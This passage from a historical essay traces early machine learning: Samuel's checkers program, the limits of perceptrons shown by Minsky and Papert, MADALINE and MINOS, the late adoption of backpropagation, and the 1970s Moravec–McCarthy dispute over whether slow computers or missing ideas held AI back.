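The program eventually stored about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape, averaging 3.8 words each. It played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice". He estimated that a better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions, which would take far too much machine time to collect. Like MENACE's matchboxes, the tape held nothing about a position that differed by one piece from a stored one. Samuel (1977) explained in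 *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that a mistake in a stored move also remains until that exact position comes up again, whereas a method that averages over many examples will largely swamp it.

### Learning by adjusting the weights

Samuel's other method changed the weights in the polynomial instead of storing positions. Nobody could tell the program a position's correct score, but Samuel reasoned that a score found by looking ahead is more reliable than one computed without looking ahead, even with the same polynomial, because the search has already played out some of the consequences. The program scored a position, then on its next turn compared that score with the one it now got by looking ahead. Later researchers developed this comparison of successive estimates into temporal-difference learning.

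Samuel called the difference delta:

delta = score from looking ahead on the next turn − original score

A positive delta suggested that the original position was better than it had seemed, so the terms that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta:

new correlation = old correlation + (s − old correlation) ÷ N

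Here s is +1 if the two signs matched and −1 if they did not. N started at 16 and doubled in stages to 256, so later games changed the correlations less. The term with the highest correlation received the largest permitted weight, and the others received smaller powers of 2 according to their correlations.

The numbers in this example are invented. The pieces are level, the polynomial has two other terms, N is 16 and the largest permitted weight is 16, or 2⁴. The original score is 10 − 16 = −6. On the next turn, looking ahead gives +6, so delta is +12.

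| | Mobility | Control of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the term | +5 | −1 |
| Weight before | 2 | 16 |
| Contribution to the score | +10 | −16 |
| Same sign as delta? | Yes | No |
| Correlation before | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correlation after | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weight after | 4 | 16 |

Mobility's correlation is now half that of central control, so its weight is 2², while central control's is 2⁴. With the new weights, the original position would have scored 20 − 16 = +4, much closer to the +6 found by looking ahead.

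Samuel pointed out that a program trained to make its own scores agree could do so perfectly by measuring something useless, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes. He prevented this by fixing the weight of piece advantage, so that captures changed the score regardless of the other terms.

Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time. When a term had repeatedly shown the lowest correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in the next one. The program practiced by playing against a copy of itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, which was meant to move Alpha away from weights that no small adjustment could improve.

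### What ten hours of play achieved

In the first test, Alpha started with equal weights on 16 arbitrarily chosen terms and played 28 games, winning 16 and losing 12. Its play was extremely poor for the first seven games, and fairly good amateurs who met it in games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable". By the end it was "a better-than-average player", but the learning was erratic, with at least 20 different terms holding the largest weight at some point.

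Samuel found that bad moves by the opponent often misled the program, because they also made delta positive. He reduced its response to positive deltas and had it replace a term every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. This result is not strictly comparable with that of the first series, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second. The weights did become steadier, however, and after 42 games the program had adjusted them 1,039 times. This method's strengths were almost the reverse of those of rote learning. The program played the middle game well but the opening poorly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner where the lone king can shelter.

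Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. That was a modest standard, since by his own later account he was not a very good player. He also had to give the program the rules, the fixed value of pieces and his list of terms before it could start.

Epoch AI, a research group that compiles estimates of training compute, estimates 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP for Samuel's program. This equals ten hours at the IBM 704's limit of 12,000 floating-point additions per second. But the program spent most of its time shifting and comparing patterns of bits, so an instruction count is a better measure of its work. One of Samuel's routines executed 16 instructions in 408 microseconds, or about 39,000 per second, which would give 1.4 billion instructions in ten hours. This rate agrees with the 704's usual rating of 0.04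 MIPS and is about six times Knight's lower rating. Epoch AI lists the program as "Samuel Neural Checkers", although it contained no neural network.

The program used almost all of those instructions to search for moves. At 30 seconds a turn, ten hours is enough for 1,200 turns, or about 18 games of average length. Samuel reports that about 20 moves per game led to a change in the weights, so there were some 350 changes in all, one for every four million or so instructions. A honeybee's nervous system performs the equivalent of those ten hours of work in about a tenth of a second, according to the middle estimate from counting synapses.

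### Methods that stood in for faster hardware

Samuel stored a board in four 36-bit words, with each bit representing a square. He numbered the squares so that a move forward to the right always added four and a move forward to the left added five. To find every piece that could move forward to the right, the program loaded the word that marked the empty squares, shifted it four places, kept only the bits that matched its own pieces, and stored the result. These four instructions checked all the pieces at once. The program also looked up bit counts in a table and replaced most multiplications with faster shifts.

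Samuel also saved space on the tape. Before saving a position, the program turned the board round if necessary so that it was always Black's turn, which nearly halved the number of positions. The program also gave each saved position an age, which it raised by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever it used the position. It deleted any position whose age reached a set limit.

The largest saving came from alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the decision. In the earlier example, the program has already scored move A at +1. When it finds a reply to move B worth −2, it can stop examining B, because the opponent can choose that reply and B is therefore worse than A. The program does not need to score the reply worth +5. John McCarthy, who gave the method its name, studied it extensively with his students at MIT.

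Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, calculated how much work pruning could save. If each position offers eight moves, looking ten moves ahead means scoring about a billion positions, which would have taken over 1,000 hours. With pruning, and with the best moves always examined first, 66,000 positions are enough, which would have taken about five minutes. Because the best order isn't known in advance, the program estimated it with a quick preliminary search. In practice, this cut the effective number of moves per position from about six to 2.6, which reduces the work by a factor of about 4,300 over ten moves but only 28 over four. By McCallum's ratings, the IBM 7094, which Samuel used in the 1960s, was about 20 times as fast as the 704, so for deep searches the improved method saved far more time than the faster computer.

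Alpha-beta pruning never changes the move the search selects. Samuel also tried riskier cuts, in which the program dropped moves that looked poor after a brief search. These sometimes removed a good sacrifice, because the compensation came too late for the brief search to find. Checkers experts thought the program still examined far too many lines, but when Samuel pruned harder, it occasionally played conspicuously badly. Its evaluation of positions was too weak to let it search as selectively as a person does.

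### The games against Nealey and the champions

The program's reputation came largely from a 1962 game it won against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces a very different assessment by Jonathan Schaeffer, who analysed the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program of the 1990s. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he did not play in the leading tournaments. The position was a draw until his sixteenth move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. The program later blundered and he could have drawn, but he missed the chance.

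Schaeffer does not identify the computer on which the program won the game. In a postal rematch the following year, the program ran on an IBM 7094 and took about a minute per move. Nealey won one of the six games and drew the other five.

Stronger opponents beat the program more decisively. Samuel reports that Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four postal games in a 1965 match, though the program drew one hurried game played in person. Schaeffer reports that the program lost all eight games it played at the 1966 world championship, four to Hellman and four to the challenger, Derek Oldbury. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, also twice beat versions from about 1967. The program could draw with a strong local player but was much weaker than the best players.

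The self-play series in Samuel's 1959 paper ran to dozens of games, and the program saved scores that came from looking ahead, not from final results. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, a popular account, is more generous. It attributes the 1962 win to thousands of games of self-play, in which the program recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss.

### Signature tables and learning from books

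The polynomial added up advantages one at a time, so it could not express that control of the centre matters more when the opponent's back row is open. Samuel had tried adding special terms for pairs of properties, but covering every pair of his 27 basic terms would have taken 1,404 such terms. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, proposed what became signature tables. His scheme sorted properties into groups of five and recorded only whether each property favoured the program, the opponent or neither. Five such properties have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and a table held a separate learned value for each. Samuel's later versions fed the outputs of these tables into further tables so that the groups could interact too.

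Samuel also switched the program from learning through games against itself and human opponents to learning from a collection of about 250,000 positions from published master play. For each position, the program compared the master's move with the alternatives and raised or lowered the table values accordingly. Since it hardly needed to look ahead, it could study 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual games.

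Samuel scored each method's agreement with the masters on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means ranking the master's move above every alternative and −1 means ranking it above none. The table shows how agreement changed as the program was trained on more moves. Both methods used the same 27 properties.

| Book moves studied | Polynomial | Signature tables |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 5,446 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
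| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 183,877 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

A score of 0.48 means the program ranked the master's move above 74 per cent of the alternatives, compared with 63 per cent for 0.26. The polynomial gained nothing from the last 130,000 moves, so neither more data nor more training time was likely to improve it. Signature tables did better, but they depended partly on better hardware, since they needed 20,956 words of memory, five times what a basic 704 had. It is less clear how much they improved actual play, because the test involved almost no looking ahead.

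### What Samuel thought was missing

In 1959, Samuel wrote that computers were already fast enough for machine learning, but that "our knowledge of the basic principles of these techniques is still rudimentary". Eight years later, he listed five defects in the earlier program: it could not invent new terms, it assumed that advantages add up, it learned slowly, it chose poorly which lines to search, and it had no strategy that lasted from one move to the next. He had made some progress on all but the first. To give the program a strategy, he tried doubling the weight of its strongest and weakest groups of properties, but the results were disappointing and he dropped the idea.

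The most serious problem was the terms missing from Samuel's list, because the program could only learn how much each listed term mattered. The experts he consulted could not put most of their knowledge into words, and he had no way for the program to discover it. A faster computer would have searched deeper, but with the same list.

Slow hardware made it harder to find better ideas. A learning run with signature tables took about ten hours, so Samuel could not test which properties to group together or how large to make the tables. More computer time would have let him try more combinations, but he doubted that even unlimited time would have settled such questions, since changing one part of the program altered the effect of the others.

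Samuel thought a randomly connected neural network might one day learn many kinds of task, but that the networks engineers could build or simulate were far too small compared with those of animals. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had likened the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm. Samuel thought this comparison was too generous for random networks such as Rosenblatt's perceptron, because a flatworm's nervous system is highly organised.

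## Why learning networks stayed at one trained layer, 1960 to 1985

Samuel's program could not create new terms, and the neural networks of the 1960s had much the same weakness. In Rosenblatt's perceptron, the association units played the role of Samuel's terms, and their wiring stayed fixed while the machine learned. A network that trained this middle layer as well as the last one could have learned which features to detect in a picture. Several groups tried to build one, but a dependable training method came into wide use only after 1986. The method takes a few lines of arithmetic, so the delay raises the question of whether the field lacked ideas or computation.

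### The exclusive-or problem

The smallest task that defeats a single trained layer is exclusive-or: answer 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and otherwise 0. A single unit answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Here x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is a constant. The four cases require:

- both off: b ≤ 0
- only the first on: w₁ + b > 0
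- only the second on: w₂ + b > 0
- both on: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first and last conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, while adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights satisfy both, so more examples or a faster machine cannot help. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) notes that a single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two switches. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite.

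Two hidden units, placed between the switches and the output, solve the problem.

| Switches on | Unit A: at least one on | Unit B: both on | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An engineer could easily design this network by hand, but training it was much harder. When the answer is wrong, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done but not whether A or B caused the error.

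A network can also keep one trained layer and use better inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and their product x₁x₂ is a third input, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ computes exclusive-or. Donald Specht at Stanford used products of this kind in the 1960s to classify electrocardiograms. But someone has to choose the products, and the Mark I's 400 sensors form 79,800 pairs.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

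In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book often blamed for ending neural network research by pointing out the exclusive-or limit. Its theorems go much further, but they apply to machines in which the hidden units are fixed and only the output unit learns. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) works through the proofs. The central idea is the order of a task, the smallest k for which a machine can do the task with hidden units that each take at most k inputs.

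Parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on, extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of inputs, n, so at least one hidden unit must be connected to all of them. Their proof considers a machine whose hidden units are each connected to at most k inputs. Rearranging the inputs never changes the right answer, so the machine stays correct when its weighted sum is averaged over every rearrangement. The averaged sum is a polynomial, of degree at most k, in the number of inputs that are on. As that number rises from 0 to n, the sum must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n. The Mark I's association units had no more than 30 wires each, so no amount of training could have taught it parity on 400 sensors.

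Another theorem concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The order needed to test for it grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares in the picture, so a picture with a thousand times as many squares raises the proven minimum about tenfold. Minsky and Papert contrasted this with a small step-by-step program that moves around the picture and never has to remember more than two locations, however large the picture is. For this task they recommended a different kind of algorithm, which a faster perceptron could not replace.

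The weights can also become enormous. Suppose each hidden unit is a mask, which fires only when all the inputs connected to it are on. To compute the parity of n inputs with a margin of 1 between odd and even, the network needs at least one weight of size 2ⁿ⁻¹ or more. That is 524,288 for 20 inputs and about 10¹²⁰ for 400. Liu calculates that the perceptron rule, starting with all weights at zero, would need at least 2ⁿ/n corrections, or about 52,000 for 20 inputs and 27 billion for 40. For some other tasks, with restricted masks, the weights grow even faster, and storing them could take more memory than a list of every possible figure.

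These figures do not apply when each hidden unit is connected to every input and has its own threshold. In that case, n hidden units are enough to compute the parity of n inputs. The first unit fires when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1. The exclusive-or network above is the case with two inputs. For 400 sensors, this design needs 400 hidden units and 160,000 identical connections, which is large for the 1960s but far below 10¹²⁰.

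Minsky and Papert had no theorem showing that networks with more than one trained layer could not learn. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called explaining or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

### MADALINE and MINOS II

Widrow's group at Stanford had been trying to build networks of more than one unit since the early 1960s. Their MADALINE, short for "many ADALINEs", had a trained first layer and a fixed second layer, which combined the first layer's outputs by a rule such as a majority vote. One version had 1,000 weights, stored in resistors that the machine adjusted by electroplating.

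The fixed second layer made it possible to guess which unit to adjust. Suppose three units have sums of −0.1, −0.8 and +0.5. The vote is two to one for −1, but the right answer is +1. The training rule adjusts the first unit, because its sum needs the smallest change to reverse the vote. Widrow and Lehr report that a MADALINE could learn about two random patterns for every weight, which would be about 2,000 for the 1,000-weight machine. A MADALINE could also learn tasks that no single ADALINE could.

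Widrow's group never found a way to train both layers. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* quotes Widrow's recollection that they would have "given our eye teeth" for a method. The group turned to filters for antennas and telephone lines, where a single ADALINE worked very well. Rosenblatt had also tried to train both layers in his 1962 book, using rules of thumb to turn output errors into errors for the hidden units. He called this a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", but it became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second.

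The US Army funded MINOS II, a learning machine at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) that stored its weights in magnetic cores. It was meant to read handwritten FORTRAN programs, which used 46 printed characters. A fixed optical device compared each character with up to 1,024 photographic masks and passed the results to the learning machine.

Duda, Hart and Munson (1967), in *Graphical-Data-Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, tested the approach by simulating both parts on a computer. In the main series, the fixed stage reduced each character to 84 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a region of the image contained an edge in a certain direction. The learning stage computed two weighted sums for each of the 46 characters and chose the character with the largest sum. The sums used 7,728 weights in total, excluding thresholds, all in one trained layer. The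 table gives error rates for writers whose printing was not used in training.

| Fixed features | Writers in training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 84 edge features, nine shifted views of each character | 12 | 23% |
| The same | 20 | 18.8% |
| 64 edge and corner features, one view | 16 | 32.2% |
| The same, plus 24 features describing the outline | 16 | 22 to 23% |

Random guessing would have been wrong 98 per cent of the time, but five people who classified similar images one at a time made errors on only about 4.5 per cent. In the last experiment in the table, the test error stopped improving after the third pass through the training data, so longer training would not have helped. Adding eight writers helped in the first series, and adding 24 hand-designed features removed nearly a third of the errors in the second.

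SRI delivered the complete system, MINOS III, to the Army in November 1968. It combined MINOS II with the optical device, a television camera and a small computer. The project's final report (Munson, 1968) describes a striking improvement when the system specialised in one person's printing, and a further gain when it combined several classifiers. The group also used the grammar of FORTRAN to correct misread characters, which Munson's *Computer Recognition of Hand-printed Text* presents as one of the project's new approaches. None of these improvements involved a trained hidden layer.

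The Army contract ended before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book did not end that project, but it may have had more effect on what researchers considered worth trying next. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) argues that evidence alone does not settle a scientific controversy, and that once one side has won, the other finds it increasingly hard to get its arguments heard. By his account, the controversy over neural networks closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

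### How backpropagation works

Widrow and Hoff's rule relies on small changes to a weight having small effects on the error. A hidden unit with a sharp threshold outputs either 0 or 1, and a small change to its weights does not alter that output unless its weighted sum is almost exactly at the threshold. Otherwise, the slope of the error is zero, and the rule cannot determine which way to adjust the weights. Removing the threshold does not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the second layer adds nothing.

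Backpropagation solves the problem by replacing the sharp step with a smooth curve. The usual choice was the S-shaped sigmoid:

output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

Its slope is output × (1 − output). For a network with one output unit, each training step then has four parts:

1. Run the network forwards and record the output h of each hidden unit and the final output y.
2. Compare y with the desired output d, and calculate the output unit's error signal: (d − y) × y × (1 − y).
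3. Pass the signal back to each hidden unit: output signal × connecting weight × h × (1 − h).
4. Change each weight by step size × the signal of the unit it leads to × the value it carried.

Suppose the input is 1, the desired output is 1, and two hidden units produce 0.8 and 0.4. Their weights to the output are 1 and −2, so the final sum is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and the output y is 0.5. The output unit's signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The first hidden unit's signal is 0.125 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the second's is 0.125 × (−2) × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.06.

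With a step size of 1, the output weights become 1.1 and −1.95. The input's weight to the first hidden unit rises by 0.02, and its weight to the second falls by 0.06. Running the network again gives about 0.53, a little closer to 1. The second hidden unit had been moving the output away from 1, so the negative signal reduced its response, and the trainer did not have to specify what either hidden unit should do.

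The backward pass finds the slopes for all the weights at once. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight, run the whole network again, and repeat this for every weight. Minsky had once experimented with a machine that worked in roughly this way, estimating one slope per cycle. Backpropagation takes about six operations per weight for each example: two in the forward pass, two in the backward pass and two to change the weight. For a network of 10,000 weights, nudging them one by one takes over 3,000 times as many operations. This factor is backpropagation's compute-equivalent gain over nudging, meaning how much it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. The gain grows with the size of the network.

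### Early inventions and late adoption

The mathematics behind backpropagation was known before 1960. The method applies the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. In the 1950s, control engineers used a close relative, the adjoint method, to calculate how an adjustment at one moment would affect a system's final state. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* describes extending that method to neural networks as a slight generalisation.

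In 1967, the Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari published a method for training networks with hidden units by following the slope of the error, but he did not pursue it. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general backward calculation in his 1970 master's thesis, which was written in Finnish and dealt with how rounding errors build up in long computations. Hardly anyone cited the thesis for decades.

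Paul Werbos, a graduate student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation for neural networks in about 1971, partly by trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into equations. By his account, his thesis committee was sceptical at first and later called a simplified version too trivial for a doctorate. He also asked Minsky for support, explaining that the method needed smooth units. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. Werbos then used backpropagation to fit a statistical model of political change, because the standard method ran too slowly, and received his doctorate in 1974. Computers of the early 1970s could therefore run backpropagation, at least on a modest model that was not a neural network.

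His work remained almost unknown. Widrow and Lehr report that David Parker rediscovered the method in 1982. The psychologist David Rumelhart also rediscovered it that year, and his 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. Liu's best guess is that the pioneers of the 1960s missed it first because of bad luck, and second because they believed real neurons were all-or-nothing devices.

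### What 1960s hardware could have trained

Minsky later said, in an interview for Olazaran's thesis, that "there were no good ideas", but also that "in 1970 the computers were perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation, which typically needed 100,000 repetitions. That number would have been no obstacle for exclusive-or. A network with two hidden units has nine weights, including constants, so 100,000 repetitions at six operations per weight come to 5.4 million operations. An IBM 704, at 12,000 floating-point additions per second, could have done that many in seven and a half minutes. Multiplications and sigmoids would have lengthened the run, but probably not beyond an hour or two.

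NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text in 1986, is a harder test. Training it on an IBM 7094 of 1962 would have been extravagant but possible. The network had 18,629 weights and, in one experiment, went through a text of 1,024 words about 50 times. If each word took up five or six characters, training required about 30 billion operations. At McCallum's rating of 0.13 MIPS, the 7094 would have needed about three days if each operation took one instruction, and a month if it took eleven, as on the CDC 6600. The weights would have fitted in memory, since Samuel's signature tables took up 20,956 words.

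Liu's longer history of the perceptron controversy attributes the decline of neural networks in the 1960s to technical limits on scaling them up. Online discussion of that history produced a bolder estimate, which concerns TD-Gammon, a program of 1992 that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Magnetic-core circuits of the 1960s could switch about 10,000 times a second. If a machine updated 10,000 weights on every cycle, it would perform 10⁸ updates a second, and the estimate puts TD-Gammon's training at 2 × 10¹³ operations:

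2 × 10¹³ operations ÷ 10⁸ per second = 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days.

Rounding this to a day in the discussion was close enough for such a rough calculation. A second argument, that a million FLOP/s cost a dollar in 1970, is badly wrong, because an IBM 370/158 would then have been worth 23 cents.

The magnetic-core estimate is weakest in assuming that all 10,000 weights could change at once. Ordinary core memory delivered one number at a time, and the IBM 704's delivered about 83,000 a second, 1,200 times slower than the estimate requires. On an IBM 7094, 2 × 10¹³ operations would have taken almost five years even if each took only one instruction. A machine that changed all its weights at once would have needed separate circuits for each weight, ten times as many weights as the 1,000-weight MADALINE, and a way to send signals backwards through them. It would also have needed smooth units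 in place of thresholds, and a computer to play the backgammon.

Such a machine would have been expensive and probably unreliable, since its stored values would have had to stay accurate through 2 × 10¹³ separate updates. By 1966, SRI had built or bought all the main parts of MINOS III, but still had to connect them before one character could pass through the whole system in a single run. Time on ordinary computers was also scarce, and Werbos took computing courses at Harvard partly for the machine hours that came with them. Researchers would also have needed many runs to find a suitable step size and number of hidden units.

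Data might have been a tighter limit than speed. A network with 84 inputs, 50 hidden units and 46 outputs has about 6,500 weights, not counting constants. Training it for 100 passes on SRI's 2,760 characters would have taken about 11 billion operations, or one to ten days on an IBM 7094. In the experiment with the outline features, SRI's single trained layer already misread only 3.5 per cent of the training characters, but it misread 22 to 23 per cent of the test characters, which came from new writers. A trained hidden layer might have found better features, or simply memorised more of the quirks of 20 writers. Martin and Pittman's *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, which applied backpropagation to a similar task in 1989, found that the number of connections had surprisingly little effect on how well a network read new characters. They suggested that a large and representative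 training sample might matter most.

Researchers also had little reason to expect backpropagation to work. Even Rumelhart and Hinton, who had the method and much faster computers in 1982, set it aside for about two years. It took over 1,000 steps to learn, and Hinton expected it to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve. He preferred another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, and spent more than a year trying to make it work. When he asked his students to program backpropagation, none of them would, partly because they thought units that sent real numbers to one another were unrealistic. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend and first tested it on a task with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. The weights did not have the pattern he expected, so he concluded that the method was not much good, but when he checked the error, it was zero.

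## The dispute between Moravec and McCarthy over computing power, 1973 to 2007

Researchers in the 1970s disagreed about why AI was progressing so slowly, with Hans Moravec blaming slow computers and John McCarthy blaming a lack of ideas. Moravec was a graduate student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where he was writing programs that used a television camera to steer a vehicle past obstacles. McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal, ran the laboratory and was Moravec's adviser.

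McCarthy had explained his view in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, a response to the critical survey of AI that the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. McCarthy conceded that AI had been only moderately successful. He thought the main difficulty was that researchers did not know how to represent general facts about the world in a form that a program could use. Most of them thought programs could not learn much for themselves until that problem was solved. He listed several faults in the way the field worked but did not include slow computers.

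### Moravec's essay of May 1976

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, started from the size of nervous systems. He wrote that about a hundred neurons are enough for most animals that stay in one place, and a thousand for slow movers such as slugs and worms. A bee's million neurons give it fast but stereotyped behaviour. Image-forming vision takes a billion, and the animals closest to human intelligence have about a hundred billion.

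Moravec also argued that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows are only distantly related, yet both solve problems. In one film he cites, an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times and finally pulls out the cork. He reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence repeatedly by trial and error, engineers should be able to do so fairly quickly.

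These examples link larger nervous systems with more complex behaviour, but they do not show that size is enough. By Moravec's figures, killer whales have brains seven times the size of a human's, and elephants six times. He accepted that people are therefore probably not the most intelligent animals individually. McCarthy thought they probably are, which would mean that something besides size matters a great deal.

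Moravec then estimated how far computers fell short of human vision. His unit was a simple operation on a whole picture, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand of these to each image, because the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one. The eye handles ten images a second, each of about a million points. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one operation on a picture of that size. The gap is therefore:

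1,000 operations × 10 images per second × 160 seconds = 1.6 million.

A program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so Moravec reduced the gap for vision to 100,000.

Moravec reached a similar figure for the whole brain by measuring how unpredictably a system can change. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, the brain produces 40 trillion bits of change per second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than 10 million, a ratio of four million, which he rounded to a million. This estimate is weaker than the first because a device that produced random noise would count as a powerful computer, and because neurons fire far less often than they could. At one spike per second, the top of the range Carlsmith uses, the same formula gives a ratio of about 45,000.

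Moravec compared the field's position with the early history of flight. Without enough power for its weight, an aircraft is "heartbreakingly difficult" to design, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers refined aerodynamics most effectively after they had some poor aeroplanes to experiment with. Samuel Langley's full-size aeroplane of 1903 is a counterexample. Its engine was about four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but it crashed on both attempts, while the Wrights had worked out how to control their aeroplane.

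The most contentious premise of Moravec's essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) was that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which existing machines were too slow to run. He argued that researchers therefore spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist, and that faster machines would let them try competing methods and see which worked. He gave his own work as an example. His vehicle program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped. Taking pictures closer together would almost certainly have improved the results with little extra programming, but it was one of several ideas that would have lengthened a run from hours to days or weeks.

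Moravec proposed to overcome the shortage of computing power by connecting a million small processors. He thought $1,000 would already buy a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that prices would fall a thousandfold in ten years, so a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986. He accused his colleagues of ignoring the shortage, partly from fear of losing funding and partly from snobbery, because they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. He pointed out that rocket engineers had built rockets without waiting to discover universal laws of rocket construction.

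### McCarthy's reply and the vision test

McCarthy replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes in a computer file dated 29 May. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also believed that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he added that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" Moravec proposed.

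These three statements are compatible. More computing power could be insufficient without new ideas and unnecessary with the best ones, but still make those ideas easier to find or use. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about what mainly limited progress. Moravec expected more computation to bring a large gain even if researchers began with their existing methods, while McCarthy expected such a gain only if better ideas came too.

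McCarthy also rejected the argument from animals. Every clever animal has a network of neurons, but evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, so a clever machine does not necessarily need one. He called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false" and tested it with Moravec's own figures. At 160 seconds each, the thousand operations for one complete picture would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model of the PDP-10, the job should take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

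This argument is strong because it distinguishes a slow program from one that doesn't work. A vision program that needs nine hours per picture is too slow to steer a vehicle, but it would still prove that the method works. By Moravec's figures, the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, so one of them could have finished the picture in under half an hour. A million points at eight bits each would have nearly filled the PDP-10's 9.4 million bits of memory, but a disk could have held the rest. The main obstacle was that nobody knew which thousand operations to run or what to do with their results.

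The test is less damaging to Moravec's broader case, because finding the right operations takes far more computation than running them once. Twenty trial pictures would have taken over a week even on the KL-10. A program that learned the operations from examples would have needed many more pictures. One pass through a million, at 160,000 seconds each, would have taken a PDP-10 about 5,000 years. McCarthy was right that nobody had a brute-force solution to vision, but slow machines could still have been the reason.

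### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's forecast for 1986 failed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he describes how his estimates changed. Between 1974 and the 1990s, the computing power he thought necessary rose a hundredfold, and he postponed the expected date by more than forty years.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, after a ten-year effort costing a few billion dollars |
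| Late 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

The third estimate scaled up from the retina by neuron count, and the fourth by volume. Moravec's forecasts all concern the speed needed to run a human-level program and leave out the compute needed to train it.

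By 1998 Moravec also had a historical explanation for the slow progress. He argued that the computers available to individual AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. AI laboratories had begun with some of the largest machines in existence, but as prices fell and the number of researchers grew, they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

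| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate price | Moravec's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
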